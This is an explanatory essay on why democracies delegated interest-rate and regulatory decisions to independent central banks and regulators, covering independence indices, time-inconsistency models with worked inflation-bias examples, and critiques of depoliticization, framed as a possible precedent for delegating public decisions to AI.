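# Delegation to central banks and independent regulators, and what it teaches about delegating decisions to AI

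## What was delegated, to whom, and when

In the study of government, delegation is a transfer of decision-making power from an elected body to another body, usually through a law that can be repealed. Economists and political scientists call the elected body the principal and the recipient the agent. When the British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, Parliament was the principal and the Bank the agent. Legislatures have always delegated to ministers, and ministers to officials they can instruct. Independent bodies, such as central banks and regulators, are public institutions run by unelected heads whom elected politicians do not directly manage. Over the past century, democracies handed control of interest rates and much of regulation to these bodies, most rapidly between about 1989 and 2000. Public agencies have recently begun to delegate parts of their own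 work to AI systems, which makes the earlier delegation to independent bodies newly relevant as a possible precedent.

### What a central bank and a regulator decide

Commercial banks keep accounts at the central bank and use the balances, known as reserves, to settle payments with one another. The central bank sets the interest rate on those balances, or on very short loans of them, which influences the rates banks charge everyone else. When it raises the rate, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and after a year or more prices rise more slowly. Hiring usually slows too, so a rate rise trades some employment for lower inflation for a while. It also moves income from borrowers to savers.

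Setting the interest rate comes late in the series of choices that *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025) describes. The legislature first writes a mandate, which sets the delegate's objective and limits. Somebody must then define the mandate in measurable terms, choose a strategy for reaching it, set the rate, and trade in financial markets so that actual rates follow. Congress has told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", but not what to do when these conflict. The Fed itself defined stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year on one index of consumer spending, whereas in Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target.

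A regulator's decisions are more varied. Take the tariff of a water company or an electricity network, a monopoly whose customers cannot go elsewhere. Many regulators start from a formula:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of the company's assets)

The company may then set its prices to bring in that sum. The regulator has to judge what a well-managed company would cost to run and what return investors need to fund new pipes or cables. On assets worth £10 billion, a return of 5 percent rather than 4 adds £100 million a year to customers' bills.

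Licensing decisions determine who may do something, such as open a bank or use a band of radio spectrum, and on what terms. Refusing a license can protect the public from a weak firm, but it also protects existing firms from a competitor. A safety rule sets a number for how much risk is tolerable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American officials spent three years and worked through 700,000 public comments to change one number in the national limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote that rule, isn't independent in the sense used here, because the president can fire its head at will. But independent safety regulators, such as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, decide the same type of question. All of these decisions need expertise, and they also determine who bears a burden.

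### Independence and accountability

A body's actual independence, meaning how far politicians leave it alone in practice, can be much less than its formal independence, which is what the law grants it. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque cite a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about a tenth came under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. A government can also grant independence by statute and then win back influence through the governors it appoints.

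Delegations also differ in what the body is free to choose. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer 1994) introduced the terms that became standard for this distinction. A central bank has goal independence if it may set the final aims of policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose the means. The paper's example of a bank with only instrument independence was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose goals were set in a contract with the government but which chose its own methods. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither, apart from some technical decisions about how to reach that rate. The Fed does not fit neatly into either type, because Congress names its aims but the Fed decides what they mean in practice and which comes first.

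Accountability is the hardest of these terms to define, because people use it for almost anything good about government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposes defining it narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. The Bank of England discloses its conduct by publishing the minutes of its interest-rate meetings and each member's vote. When inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must justify the Bank's conduct in an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister, explaining the miss and the planned response. New Zealand is a clearer example of consequences, because its 1989 law let the government dismiss a governor whose performance against the agreed target was inadequate.

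Under Bovens's definition, transparency alone is not accountability, since a body can publish everything without any particular forum having to examine it. A sanction must be possible but need not be imposed, and it may be informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum may be the principal, as when a parliament questions a minister, or a body that delegated nothing, such as a court or an auditor. The institution that finds the fault need not impose the penalty; auditors commonly expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, unlike consulting the public before a decision. A central bank can therefore set interest rates without taking instructions and still have to answer for them afterward.

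### From the railroads to the euro

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railroads. Caputo describes it as the first modern federal regulatory agency, with a staff of experts and some insulation from short-term politics. Railroad rates had become too numerous and too technical for judges and legislators to handle quickly enough. Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates in 1906 and created similar commissions, among them the Federal Trade Commission in 1914. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld for-cause removal, the rule that a president may dismiss a commissioner only for stated reasons such as misconduct. The Court overruled that precedent in June 2026.

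Congress established the Federal Reserve in 1913 to prevent or limit banking panics, according to Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015). The Fed became independent of the government later, in stages. The secretary of the Treasury sat on its board until 1936. From 1942 the Fed held down the interest rate on government bonds so that the Treasury could pay for the war cheaply, and it continued to do so after the war while prices rose. An accord between the Fed and the Treasury ended this commitment in March 1951. Congress had not amended the Federal Reserve Act to bring this about, so the Fed's actual independence increased while its formal independence stayed the same.

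West Germany's Bundesbank, by contrast, was formally independent from its beginning in 1957. Its statute freed it from government instructions and charged it with safeguarding the currency. Ministers could attend its council and delay a decision by up to two weeks, but they could not vote. Few countries copied it for three decades, until the inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s changed minds. By 1994 Debelle and Fischer described a "new orthodoxy" in favor of independence, which they traced to the Bundesbank's record, to statistical studies linking independence with lower inflation, and to the theory of time inconsistency (the problem that the best policy to promise today is no longer the best to carry out once people have relied on the promise). Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, also points to the opening of capital markets, which made an independent central bank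 a useful signal to foreign investors, and to promotion by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

Under New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the movement's most explicit contract, the finance minister and the governor agreed on a published inflation target, and the bank was then free to choose how to reach it. The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed in 1992, required national central banks in the planned monetary union to be independent. It also laid the basis for the European Central Bank (ECB), which opened in 1998. Because the ECB's independence rests on an international treaty, no single parliament can repeal it. In *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, ECB board member Schnabel (2026) counts the bank among the world's most independent for that reason.

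Britain was late to make its central bank independent. Independence was "all the rage" in 1994, as Debelle recalled in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017), but the Treasury still directed the Bank of England. In May 1997, within a week of winning a general election, the Labour government gave the Bank control of interest rates but kept the choice of target. By the turn of the millennium, Schnabel observes, independence was the norm in advanced economies and spreading quickly in emerging ones.

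Independent regulators multiplied in Europe over the same years, for partly different reasons. European governments had mostly owned their telephone, gas and power companies and had controlled prices as owners. Once they sold these companies, someone had to restrain the private monopolies, and a ministry that still held shares in the old company had a conflict of interest in regulating it and its new rivals. Britain set up a telecommunications regulator in 1984, the year it privatized British Telecom, then one for gas in 1986 and others for water and electricity in 1989. From 1990 European law required member states to separate the regulation of telecommunications from the running of the telephone company, and legislation of 2009 required energy regulators to be independent of government. Competition authorities review mergers and prosecute cartels. Germany's, the federal cartel office, began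 work in 1958, and Italy founded its own in 1990.

### Counting the spread

To compare central bank independence across countries, researchers turn central bank statutes into scores. Romelli's index covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and scores 42 questions from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The sample questions below come from the coding rules in Romelli's companion *Notes on the Central Bank Independence – Extended (CBIE) index* (2024).

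| Provision in the law | A high-scoring answer | A zero-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's term | More than 8 years (1) | Less than 4 years |
| Dismissal of the governor | Only for non-policy reasons (0.83) | At the executive's discretion |
| Who formulates monetary policy | The central bank alone (1) | The central bank has no say |
| Price stability | Sole or primary objective (1) | Not among the objectives |
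| Advances to the government | Prohibited (1) | No legal limit |
| Supervision of commercial banks | Entrusted to another body (1) | Entrusted to the central bank alone |

The questions fall into six groups, and the final score is the average of the six group averages. The fourteen questions about the governor and board therefore count for one sixth of the score in total, the same as the single question about objectives. A reform that raises price stability from equal rank with economic growth to first place adds 0.125 to a country's score. A reform that lets the executive dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy, rather than at will, adds about 0.01.

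The scoring is also conceptually odd. A law that ties the bank to price stability takes away goal independence, in Debelle and Fischer's sense, but raises the score. Romelli concedes this and follows earlier researchers in treating the item as partly a measure of how much weight the law gives to controlling inflation. A central bank also loses points when it takes over the supervision of commercial banks, even though this gives it more power. It earns points for publishing audited accounts, which is a matter of accountability rather than independence.

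With those cautions, the trend is clearly upward. The average score in Romelli's data rose only from 0.438 in the 1950s to 0.461 in the 1980s, but reached 0.672 in 2018–2023. Part of the rise may reflect a changing sample, which grew from 110 countries in the 1980s to 155. Romelli counts 370 reforms over the century, of which 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. Reforms peaked in 1998, when the European Central Bank took charge of monetary policy for the euro countries. Romelli counts countries rather than banks, so one regional reform can shift an average a long way. In 2010 new rules at the Central Bank of West African States, which serves eight countries, raised its score from 0.36 to 0.81 and brought the average for low-income countries close to that of rich ones.

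A still wider dataset, from Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025), covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023, including many that earlier collections left out because their laws were hard to find. Those countries tend to have less independent central banks, and the world average since 2010 comes out lower, between 0.58 and 0.6. About a quarter (42) of the 174 reforms Garriga records since 2000 cut independence, much the same share as in Romelli's longer series.

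All these figures describe legal independence. By Garriga's measure, Japan, India and Australia did not have legally independent central banks at the end of 2023, though Australian governments have recognized the Reserve Bank's independence in published agreements since 1996. The choice of index can also change the size of a result. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied around 60 countries between 1996 and 2018 and found that legal independence falls as populist rhetoric within a country rises, by about 4.6 percentage points on Romelli's index and 11.7 on Garriga's. Populist governments were no more likely than others to remove governors early, so counting dismissals, a common proxy for actual independence, would have missed the change.

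### Four positions on the transfer

Supporters of delegation as a form of commitment, including Schnabel, argue that it lets governments keep promises they would otherwise be tempted to break. Critics concerned about democracy argue that it takes political choices away from voters and presents them as technical ones. Advocates of executive control argue that officials who exercise public power must answer to the elected head of government, who should be able to direct or dismiss them. Others, the best known being the former central banker Paul Tucker, argue that delegation to unelected officials can be legitimate, but only under strict conditions, starting with a clear goal that the legislature has set.

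## The case that governments need to bind themselves

Supporters of delegation argue that a government that sets interest rates itself will not stick to a choice of low inflation, because of time inconsistency. González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, describes this problem as the basic economic rationale for independent central banks. The argument applies even to a well-informed, honest government that looks beyond the next election and wants exactly what its citizens want.

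### Why a good government breaks its promises

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained the problem with the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses, because protecting them would cost too much. Suppose the government announces that it will build no dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the best thing to do. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, the promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to work on it, but afterward the public would gain if the government canceled the patent and let everyone copy the invention.

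Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policies will be chosen in the same way. The best overall plan usually fails this test. People act partly on the policy they expect in the future, and a government making a plan takes that influence into account. Once people have acted, a government choosing again has no reason to consider that influence. The new choice will match the plan only if expectations of policy did not affect people's behavior, or if the effects made no difference to welfare.

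Kydland and Prescott were attacking the way economists then advised governments. Those economists used optimal control theory, a mathematical method for steering a system by picking the best action in each situation as it arises. The method suits rockets because, unlike wage bargainers and investors, they do not anticipate what their controllers will do. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules rather than have discretion, though not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". By discretion they meant the freedom to do whatever is best in the current situation.

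### The inflation bias, worked through

In monetary policy the decision that people make in advance is about wages. Unions and employers agree on pay for the coming year with some rate of inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. Barro and Gordon (1983) developed this case into a model that economists still teach. A common version has two equations:

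y = yn + a(π − πe)

loss = b(y − yn − k)² + π²

In the first equation, y is output, yn is its normal level, π is inflation and πe is the inflation that people expected. The number a measures how strongly output responds to unexpected inflation. The second equation adds up what society dislikes, which is inflation and output that misses its preferred level. Society would prefer output to be higher than normal by an amount k, perhaps because taxes on work keep employment too low, and b is the weight it puts on missing that level. For simplicity the ideal inflation rate is zero, but π can also stand for the distance from another ideal, such as 2 percent.

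Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and k = 4, with everything in percent. The government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If the government keeps its promise, output stays at its normal level, 4 points below what society would like, and the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8.

Once wages are fixed, however, a little inflation looks like a bargain. Going from zero to 0.1 percent adds only 0.01 to the loss through inflation, while the extra output takes almost 0.4 off it. Further inflation brings less and less benefit at a growing cost, and the two balance at

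π = (πe + 4) / 3

With expected inflation (πe) at zero, this gives inflation of 1.33 percent. Output rises 1.33 points above normal and the loss falls to 5.33, less than the loss from keeping the promise.

The gain cannot last, because it came from the wage bargainers' mistake. If they expect 1.33 percent inflation next time, the formula gives 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it gives 1.93. The process settles at 2 percent, the only rate at which the government has no reason to depart from what people expect. Well-informed people can work out the government's incentives and expect 2 percent from the beginning. Inflation then surprises no one, so output returns to normal, but inflation remains at 2 percent and the loss is now 8 + 2² = 12.

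| People expect | Government delivers | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% (promise kept) | 0 | 8 |
| 0% | 1.33% (promise broken) | +1.33 | 5.33 |
| 2% | 2% (discretion) | 0 | 12 |
| 2% | 0% (unexpected restraint) | −2 | 18 |

The last row shows why a government cannot escape the inflation bias, here 2 percent, by suddenly holding prices flat. If wages already allow for 2 percent inflation, labor becomes too expensive and output falls. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the award of their Nobel prize, uses the same reasoning to explain why high inflation persisted in many countries during the 1970s while their governments kept promising to end it. Oil shocks and slower productivity growth also contributed in those years, so the decade is consistent with the theory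 but does not prove it.

In general, inflation under discretion equals a × b × k. A government that cares more about jobs has a higher b, so it gets higher inflation but no extra jobs.

Concern for its reputation might restrain the government without any change in the law. Barro and Gordon (1983) examined this possibility in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. In the example, breaking a believed promise gains the government 2.67 this year (8 less 5.33). Suppose that people then expect 2 percent inflation for a year before they trust it again. That year is worse by 4 (12 instead of 8), so cheating is worthwhile only if the government values next year less than two-thirds as much as this one. A government that values next year only a quarter as much cannot credibly promise inflation below about 0.9 percent. Barro and Gordon likewise found outcomes between the ideal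 rule and discretion, which move closer to discretion as the policymaker discounts the future more heavily. A government that expects to lose an election soon will therefore find it hard to rely on its reputation.

### Rules, conservative bankers and contracts

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, such as a constant growth rate for the money supply, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. They suggested that Congress pass such rules with a two-year delay before any change took effect. But nobody can write a rule in advance for every war, banking panic or oil shock. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper presented in 1986, Rogoff adds that a vague emergency clause invites abuse, while a detailed one is hard for outsiders to monitor.

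Delegating to a person leaves room for judgment. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's b in the example is 0.25 and society's is 0.5, people now expect 1 percent inflation, because they know the banker will not go beyond it, and society's loss falls from 12 to 9. In Rogoff's account, Congress may complain that interest rates are too high, and mean it, because once wages are fixed it would prefer more inflation. It reappoints the banker anyway, to keep next year's expectations low.

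Supply shocks are the reason not to appoint a banker who cares only about inflation. A supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, lowers output and raises prices together. Suppose a shock would cut output by 3 points if inflation did not move. A government with discretion lets inflation rise a point above what people expected, which limits the fall in output to 2 points. Rogoff's banker allows only 0.6 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 2.4 points. A banker who cares only about inflation allows none, and output falls by the full 3 points.

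The table below compares these arrangements, with every loss measured by society's own preferences. The last column assumes that good and bad shocks of 3 points are equally likely.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Inflation and output after a bad shock | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 2% | 12 | 3%, −2 | 15 |
| Conservative banker (b = 0.25) | 1% | 9 | 1.6%, −2.4 | 12.24 |
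| Banker who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 0% | 8 | 0%, −3 | 12.5 |
| Banker under a performance contract (b = 0.5) | 0% | 8 | 1%, −2 | 11 |

With shocks this large, the moderate banker does slightly better than the fanatic. Rogoff showed that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

The bottom row comes from *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995), which keeps a banker who shares society's preferences but changes the banker's incentives. In the example, the contract would impose a loss of 4 units on the banker, in pay or prestige, for each point of inflation. This exactly cancels the temptation to create surprise inflation, so the inflation bias disappears. Because the penalty is the same for every point, the banker still weighs extra inflation against lost output as society would want when a shock arrives.

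Real contracts are harder to write. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, concedes that a simple charge on inflation works only if the banker weighs inflation against jobs as society does; otherwise the terms must be more complicated. A threat of dismissal can have the same effect as the charge, and Walsh thought that New Zealand's 1989 law, with its agreed target and dismissible governor, came closest to the theory. Lars Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a target can replace the contract if the government sets it below the inflation rate it wants by the size of the bias. In the example, that means telling the bank to aim for −2 percent to get zero. The target and the contract are no longer equivalent when a fall in employment this year persists into the next.

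Walsh also gives a reason not to let the bank write its own mandate. If society gains by appointing a central banker tougher on inflation than itself, that banker likewise gains by handing policy to someone tougher still. A bank free to choose the standard it is judged by would therefore end up putting no weight on unemployment, however much the public cared about it. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, this supports instrument independence but not goal independence.

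In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping Rogoff's conservative banker but letting the government override the bank if it accepted a penalty. Suppose people expect 1 percent inflation. In a normal year the government would gain 0.67 units by overriding the banker. After a shock of 3 points it would gain 1.7, and after a shock of 9 points, 5.2. If the government would lose 3 units through the embarrassment of an override, it would override the banker only after the 9-point shock. The banker can make the same calculation, and after such a shock will allow just enough inflation to make an override not worthwhile, so the power changes policy without being used. Lohmann's result assumes that the government can set the penalty and choose the banker's preferences more precisely than any appointment process allows. Britain and New Zealand both have override powers of roughly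 this type.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

All these remedies assume that the government will leave the arrangement alone once wages are fixed. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation has no obvious way to keep a promise about its central bank. It can decline to enforce the contract, dismiss the governor or change the law, and it has the same motive to do so as it had to inflate. McCallum wrote that contracts with central banks "merely relocate" the problem. Rogoff had already considered a similar criticism in the 1986 paper, that the central bank is a "mere veil" over the government if the legislature can take back control whenever it likes.

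One reply is that the commitment does not have to be permanent. Surprise inflation works only while wages and other contracts remain fixed. If the hearings, debates and votes needed to repeal the bank's independence take longer than that, people will have adjusted their wages before the government regains control, and the inflation will no longer surprise them. Rogoff made this argument from legislative delay, and Kydland and Prescott's two-year wait relies on the same timing. Rogoff also saw a weakness in the argument, which is that someone in the legislature has to want the delay, and nobody would in a model where all citizens are identical. In practice, creditors lose from surprise inflation and debtors gain, so the commitment holds partly because creditors defend it.

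A second reply is that a government is punished more for breaking an institution than for breaking a promise. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, calls this punishment an audience cost. A minister who said that inflation would fall can claim to have been misunderstood, but one who fires the governor for refusing to cut rates can't, and the firing will be front-page news. Voters may punish the government, unions may ask for higher wages and investors may move their money abroad. Lohmann compares the difference to that between discussing marriage in a restaurant and saying yes in a church full of relatives. The punishment also depends on who is watching. Voters notice a dismissal or a devaluation, but few know the central bank's money-supply target, so only specialists will punish a government for missing it.

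Political institutions can make a delegation even harder to renegotiate. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answer McCallum by arguing that Western democracies have such institutions. Their example is the European Central Bank, which is protected by treaty. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, in *The limits of delegation*, study veto players, meaning parties or chambers whose consent a change requires. They find that veto players can make promises more credible, but that the effect depends on conditions such as who controls the agenda.

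*The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos, 2015) reports that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt threatened to use his parliamentary majority to change the Bundesbank's statute. It also cites Lohmann's research on the postwar decades, which found that the bank's actual independence varied with the number of partisan vetoes in the political system. Delegation is therefore most credible where power is already divided, and least credible under a government that controls everything, even though people have most reason to doubt that government's promises. The paper cites research suggesting that closed political systems tend to fix their exchange rate to a foreign currency instead, since anyone can see whether they have kept the rate fixed.

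Governments do try to take their powers back. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea and Garriga, 2022) attributes the intensity of these challenges to how far the government's preferences have moved from the bank's and how many procedural hurdles protect the status quo. McCallum's objection therefore defeats the claim that delegation solves the commitment problem, but it is much weaker against the more modest claim that delegation makes breaking a promise slower, more visible and more damaging to the government. In the example, a government gains 2.67 units from betraying people's trust, so the protection only has to impose a slightly larger loss.

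McCallum's other, more fundamental criticism is that nothing forces a central bank to chase output above its normal level. If it aims for normal output, k is zero and so is the inflation bias, and it can still respond to recessions. Alan Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, argued much the same in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998). He wrote that central bankers know that pushing unemployment too low would be inflationary, and so they don't do it. This criticism weakens the model as a description of central bankers, but does less damage to it as a description of elected governments, whose temptations are the reason for having independent central bankers.

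In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), McCallum bases the case for central bank independence on timing. When a central bank loosens policy, output and employment start to rise within two or three months, but inflation takes a year or two to rise. When it tightens, output and employment fall before inflation does. Politicians facing an election are impatient, so they will lean toward inflation. Economists of nearly every school accept that these lags exist, and the argument does not assume that wage bargainers can solve the government's equations. But because it depends on politicians having shorter horizons than the public interest requires, it does not show that a perfectly public-spirited government would need to bind itself.

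Governments may have delegated for reasons other than these, and Fernández-Albertos reviews several. Coalition partners may hand control of interest rates to a central bank so that neither has to trust the other's finance minister, and a government may want to limit what its successors can do. Margaret Thatcher rejected independence for the Bank of England partly because it would "reduce the electorate's fear of a Labor government". Binding successors can be a useful commitment, but it can also let a government keep control over policy after losing an election.

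### Power lines and telephone networks

For regulators, the promise is about prices, and investors have to believe it. Kydland and Prescott noticed the problem during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Some politicians wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued, correctly, that this could not affect investments already made. But companies deciding whether to look for new oil could expect the same treatment later, so they would invest less.

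Utilities are an extreme case because their assets are useless elsewhere. Suppose a power line costs £100 million to build and £2 million a year to run. Investors who want a 5 percent return need revenue of £7 million a year, leaving aside wear and tear. Once the line is built, its owners are better off running it for revenue of £3 million a year than switching it off. A government could therefore cut charges to that level before an election, which would please customers without interrupting the supply. Investors who foresee this will not build, or will ask for a higher return to cover the risk. If they ask for 6 percent, customers pay an extra £1 million a year even if the government never cuts charges.

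Privatization made this risk pressing, because governments were asking private investors to finance networks that the state had paid for. Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. In Jamaica, a regulatory commission with wide discretion held prices down in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Investment suffered, and the government took over the company in 1975. Investment recovered after the government privatized the network in the 1980s under a license that guaranteed a rate of return and that courts could enforce, with a final appeal to judges in London. Levy and Spiller concluded that quite different regulatory systems can attract investment if they set limits on the regulator's discretion that are hard to change and that someone can enforce.

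That conclusion supports independent regulators less than it may seem to. In Jamaica, a contract and a court protected investors, and a regulator with free discretion was part of the danger. Independence stops the minister from controlling prices, but the regulator still can. It helps most where the law also requires the regulator to let an efficient company recover its costs.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, turned the credibility argument into a general theory of such agencies. *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) distinguishes delegating to save time and use others' expertise from delegating to make a commitment. A minister who lacks time to inspect factories wants inspectors who share the minister's aims and follow instructions. But to make investors believe a promise, the minister needs a delegate who will refuse instructions, because one who obeys adds nothing to the minister's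 own word. Majone compares this delegate to a trustee, who holds property for others and does not take orders from its former owner. The usual advice to principals, to choose a loyal agent and watch them closely, would undermine the commitment.

If governments delegate to gain credibility, regulators should be most independent where investors have most to fear. Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002) by scoring the legal independence of West European regulators. As the theory predicts, economic regulators, especially those for utilities, were more independent than regulators in areas such as food safety or the environment. Regulators were less independent in countries with many veto players. Gilardi's explanation was that policy is hard to change in these countries, so investors already have some protection and independent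 regulators are less needed. But the studies that Fernández-Albertos reviews find that central banks are more independent in federal countries. Veto players may therefore replace an independent body in one field and support it in another, and the credibility theory alone does not predict which they will do.

### What to delegate and what to keep

Time inconsistency alone would justify delegating much more than interest rates. The Royal Swedish Academy gives the example of taxing savings. Before people save, a government has good reason to keep the tax on capital moderate to avoid discouraging them. Once they have saved, the tax can no longer discourage them, and the government's best policy at that point is to take all the income from capital before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its revenue from wages. That outcome is far worse than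 2 percent inflation, yet no democracy lets a tax authority set tax rates with the independence its central bank has.

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini ask which tasks should go to each type of official. They assume that politicians want re-election, which requires results good enough to satisfy voters, while bureaucrats want a reputation for ability among their peers and future employers. When a task is technical and nobody knows who is good at it, bureaucrats work hard to prove their ability, whereas a politician's extra effort does less to change the odds of winning. Such tasks should therefore go to bureaucrats, while tasks in which effort matters more than talent suit politicians better.

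In the model, it is unclear whether policies that mainly redistribute income should be delegated. Much depends on whether the legislature can tell the bureaucrat what a fair division would be. Politicians prefer to keep these tasks because favors to particular groups help them assemble a majority, so their choices about delegation are a poor guide to which tasks they ought to delegate.

Blinder had pressed the point in *Is Government Too Political?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1997). He argued that the usual reasons for an independent Fed also apply to tax policy: it is technical, its painful effects come before its benefits, and politicians are tempted to interfere for short-term gain. Congress could settle the broad aims, such as how heavily to tax the rich relative to the poor, and leave an independent authority to draft the code, which Congress would then accept or reject as a whole. Congress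 has not taken up the idea. A defender of the existing division could answer that the details of tax law decide who pays, so little is left to delegate once the value judgments are taken out. That defender would have to explain why the same argument does not apply to central banks, since interest rates also move income between borrowers and savers.

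## The case that delegation takes political choices away from voters

Many critics of delegation think the argument does apply to central banks. Interest rates help determine who has a job and whose debts grow, and these critics say that voters in a democracy should be able to change such decisions by changing the government. They claim that governments delegate so that somebody else takes the blame, and also that the choices they give away create winners and losers. Either claim could be true without the other, since a minister might delegate a purely technical task to avoid blame or a deeply political one for the public good.

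### Delegating the blame

Depoliticization means moving a decision away from elected politicians, or presenting it as technical, so that the public no longer sees them as responsible for it. The political scientist Peter Burnham popularized the term in 2001 with a study of Britain's new Labour government, which he said governed by placing the political character of decisions "at one remove". Buller and Whisker (2020), in *Inter-organisational Distrust and the Political Economy of Central Bank Independence*, summarize how ministers expect to benefit on this account. If an independent central bank convinces the markets, the economy does better and the government gains at the next election. If inflation stays high anyway, the bank takes the blame. In Burnham's view, little power has moved, because ministers still write the bank's mandate and can change its target.

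The practice is older than the independent central banks of the 1990s. Burnham, in *Neo-liberalism, Crisis and the Contradictions of Depoliticisation* (2017), traces it to Keynesian governments, which adjusted spending and interest rates to keep employment high. Burnham has also studied the minimum lending rate, which replaced the Bank of England's announced rate in October 1972. It was set by formula at the average rate at the latest auction of Treasury bills plus half a percentage point, rounded up to the next quarter point. A rise could then appear to come from the market. But the Bank set the formula aside in November 1973, when it wanted a rate of 13 percent, and dropped it in 1978.

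In 2006 Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller sorted such methods into three tactics: institutions, rules and persuasion. Handing a decision to an institution is the most familiar. In 1999 the Labour government set up the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which judges whether a new drug does enough good to justify its price. Ministers could then point to the experts when the health service refused to pay for a cancer drug. But ministers were never completely separated from these decisions. In 2005 the health secretary pressed a local health authority to fund Herceptin, a breast cancer drug, before the institute had assessed it.

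A government can bind itself with a rule instead of creating a new body. In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which obliged it to hold the pound close to 2.95 German marks. High interest rates then looked like a requirement of membership rather than the chancellor's choice. But investors can bet against a fixed exchange rate. On one day in September 1992, with the economy weak, the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent, announced a further rise to 15, and then gave up and left the mechanism. The rule hadn't protected the Conservatives from blame, and their reputation for economic competence took years to recover.

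A government can take a choice away from voters without creating a body or a rule if it persuades the public that no choice exists. Wamsley (2025), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, describes how the centrist governments of the 1990s presented global financial markets as forcing them to adopt certain policies. In 2005, Tony Blair said that people who wanted to debate globalization "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer."

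Burnham's explanation of why governments do this has drawn more criticism than his description of what they do. The explanation draws on Open Marxism, which holds that the state must keep a capitalist economy working while appearing neutral between classes. Wamsley objects that if everything a government does serves that end, the theory cannot distinguish depoliticization from the ordinary business of a capitalist state. Buller and Flinders argue in *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy* (2005) that causes inside Britain also mattered, alongside the changes in international finance that Burnham had emphasized. Gerard Strange disputes Burnham's picture of Labour, arguing that the party still practiced a form of Keynesianism within limits it had accepted. Burnham has also resisted broader uses of the term. *Depoliticisation* (2014) ties it to what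 the people running the state do in a crisis, arguing that looser uses lead to the claim that "depoliticisation is everywhere".

### Political cover at the Federal Reserve

Some of the best archival evidence of blame avoidance comes from the Federal Reserve, though the case is unusual because the Fed was the delegate, not the principal. On October 6, 1979, with inflation at about 12 percent, its new chairman, Paul Volcker, announced that the Fed would concentrate on controlling the supply of bank reserves and let short-term interest rates move more freely. If the Fed supplies fewer reserves than banks want, they bid against one another for them and the overnight rate rises. The rate rose to about 19 percent in 1981, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982.

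The sociologist Greta Krippner read the transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings for *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011) and found officials repeatedly mentioning the political cover that money-supply targets gave them. They could say that the Fed controlled the quantity of money and the market set the interest rate. Volcker also knew that the targets already had supporters in Congress, which made it harder for Congress to attack them. In Krippner's account, adopting the targets was part of a longer effort by American officials to escape responsibility for deciding who should bear the costs of a slower-growing economy.

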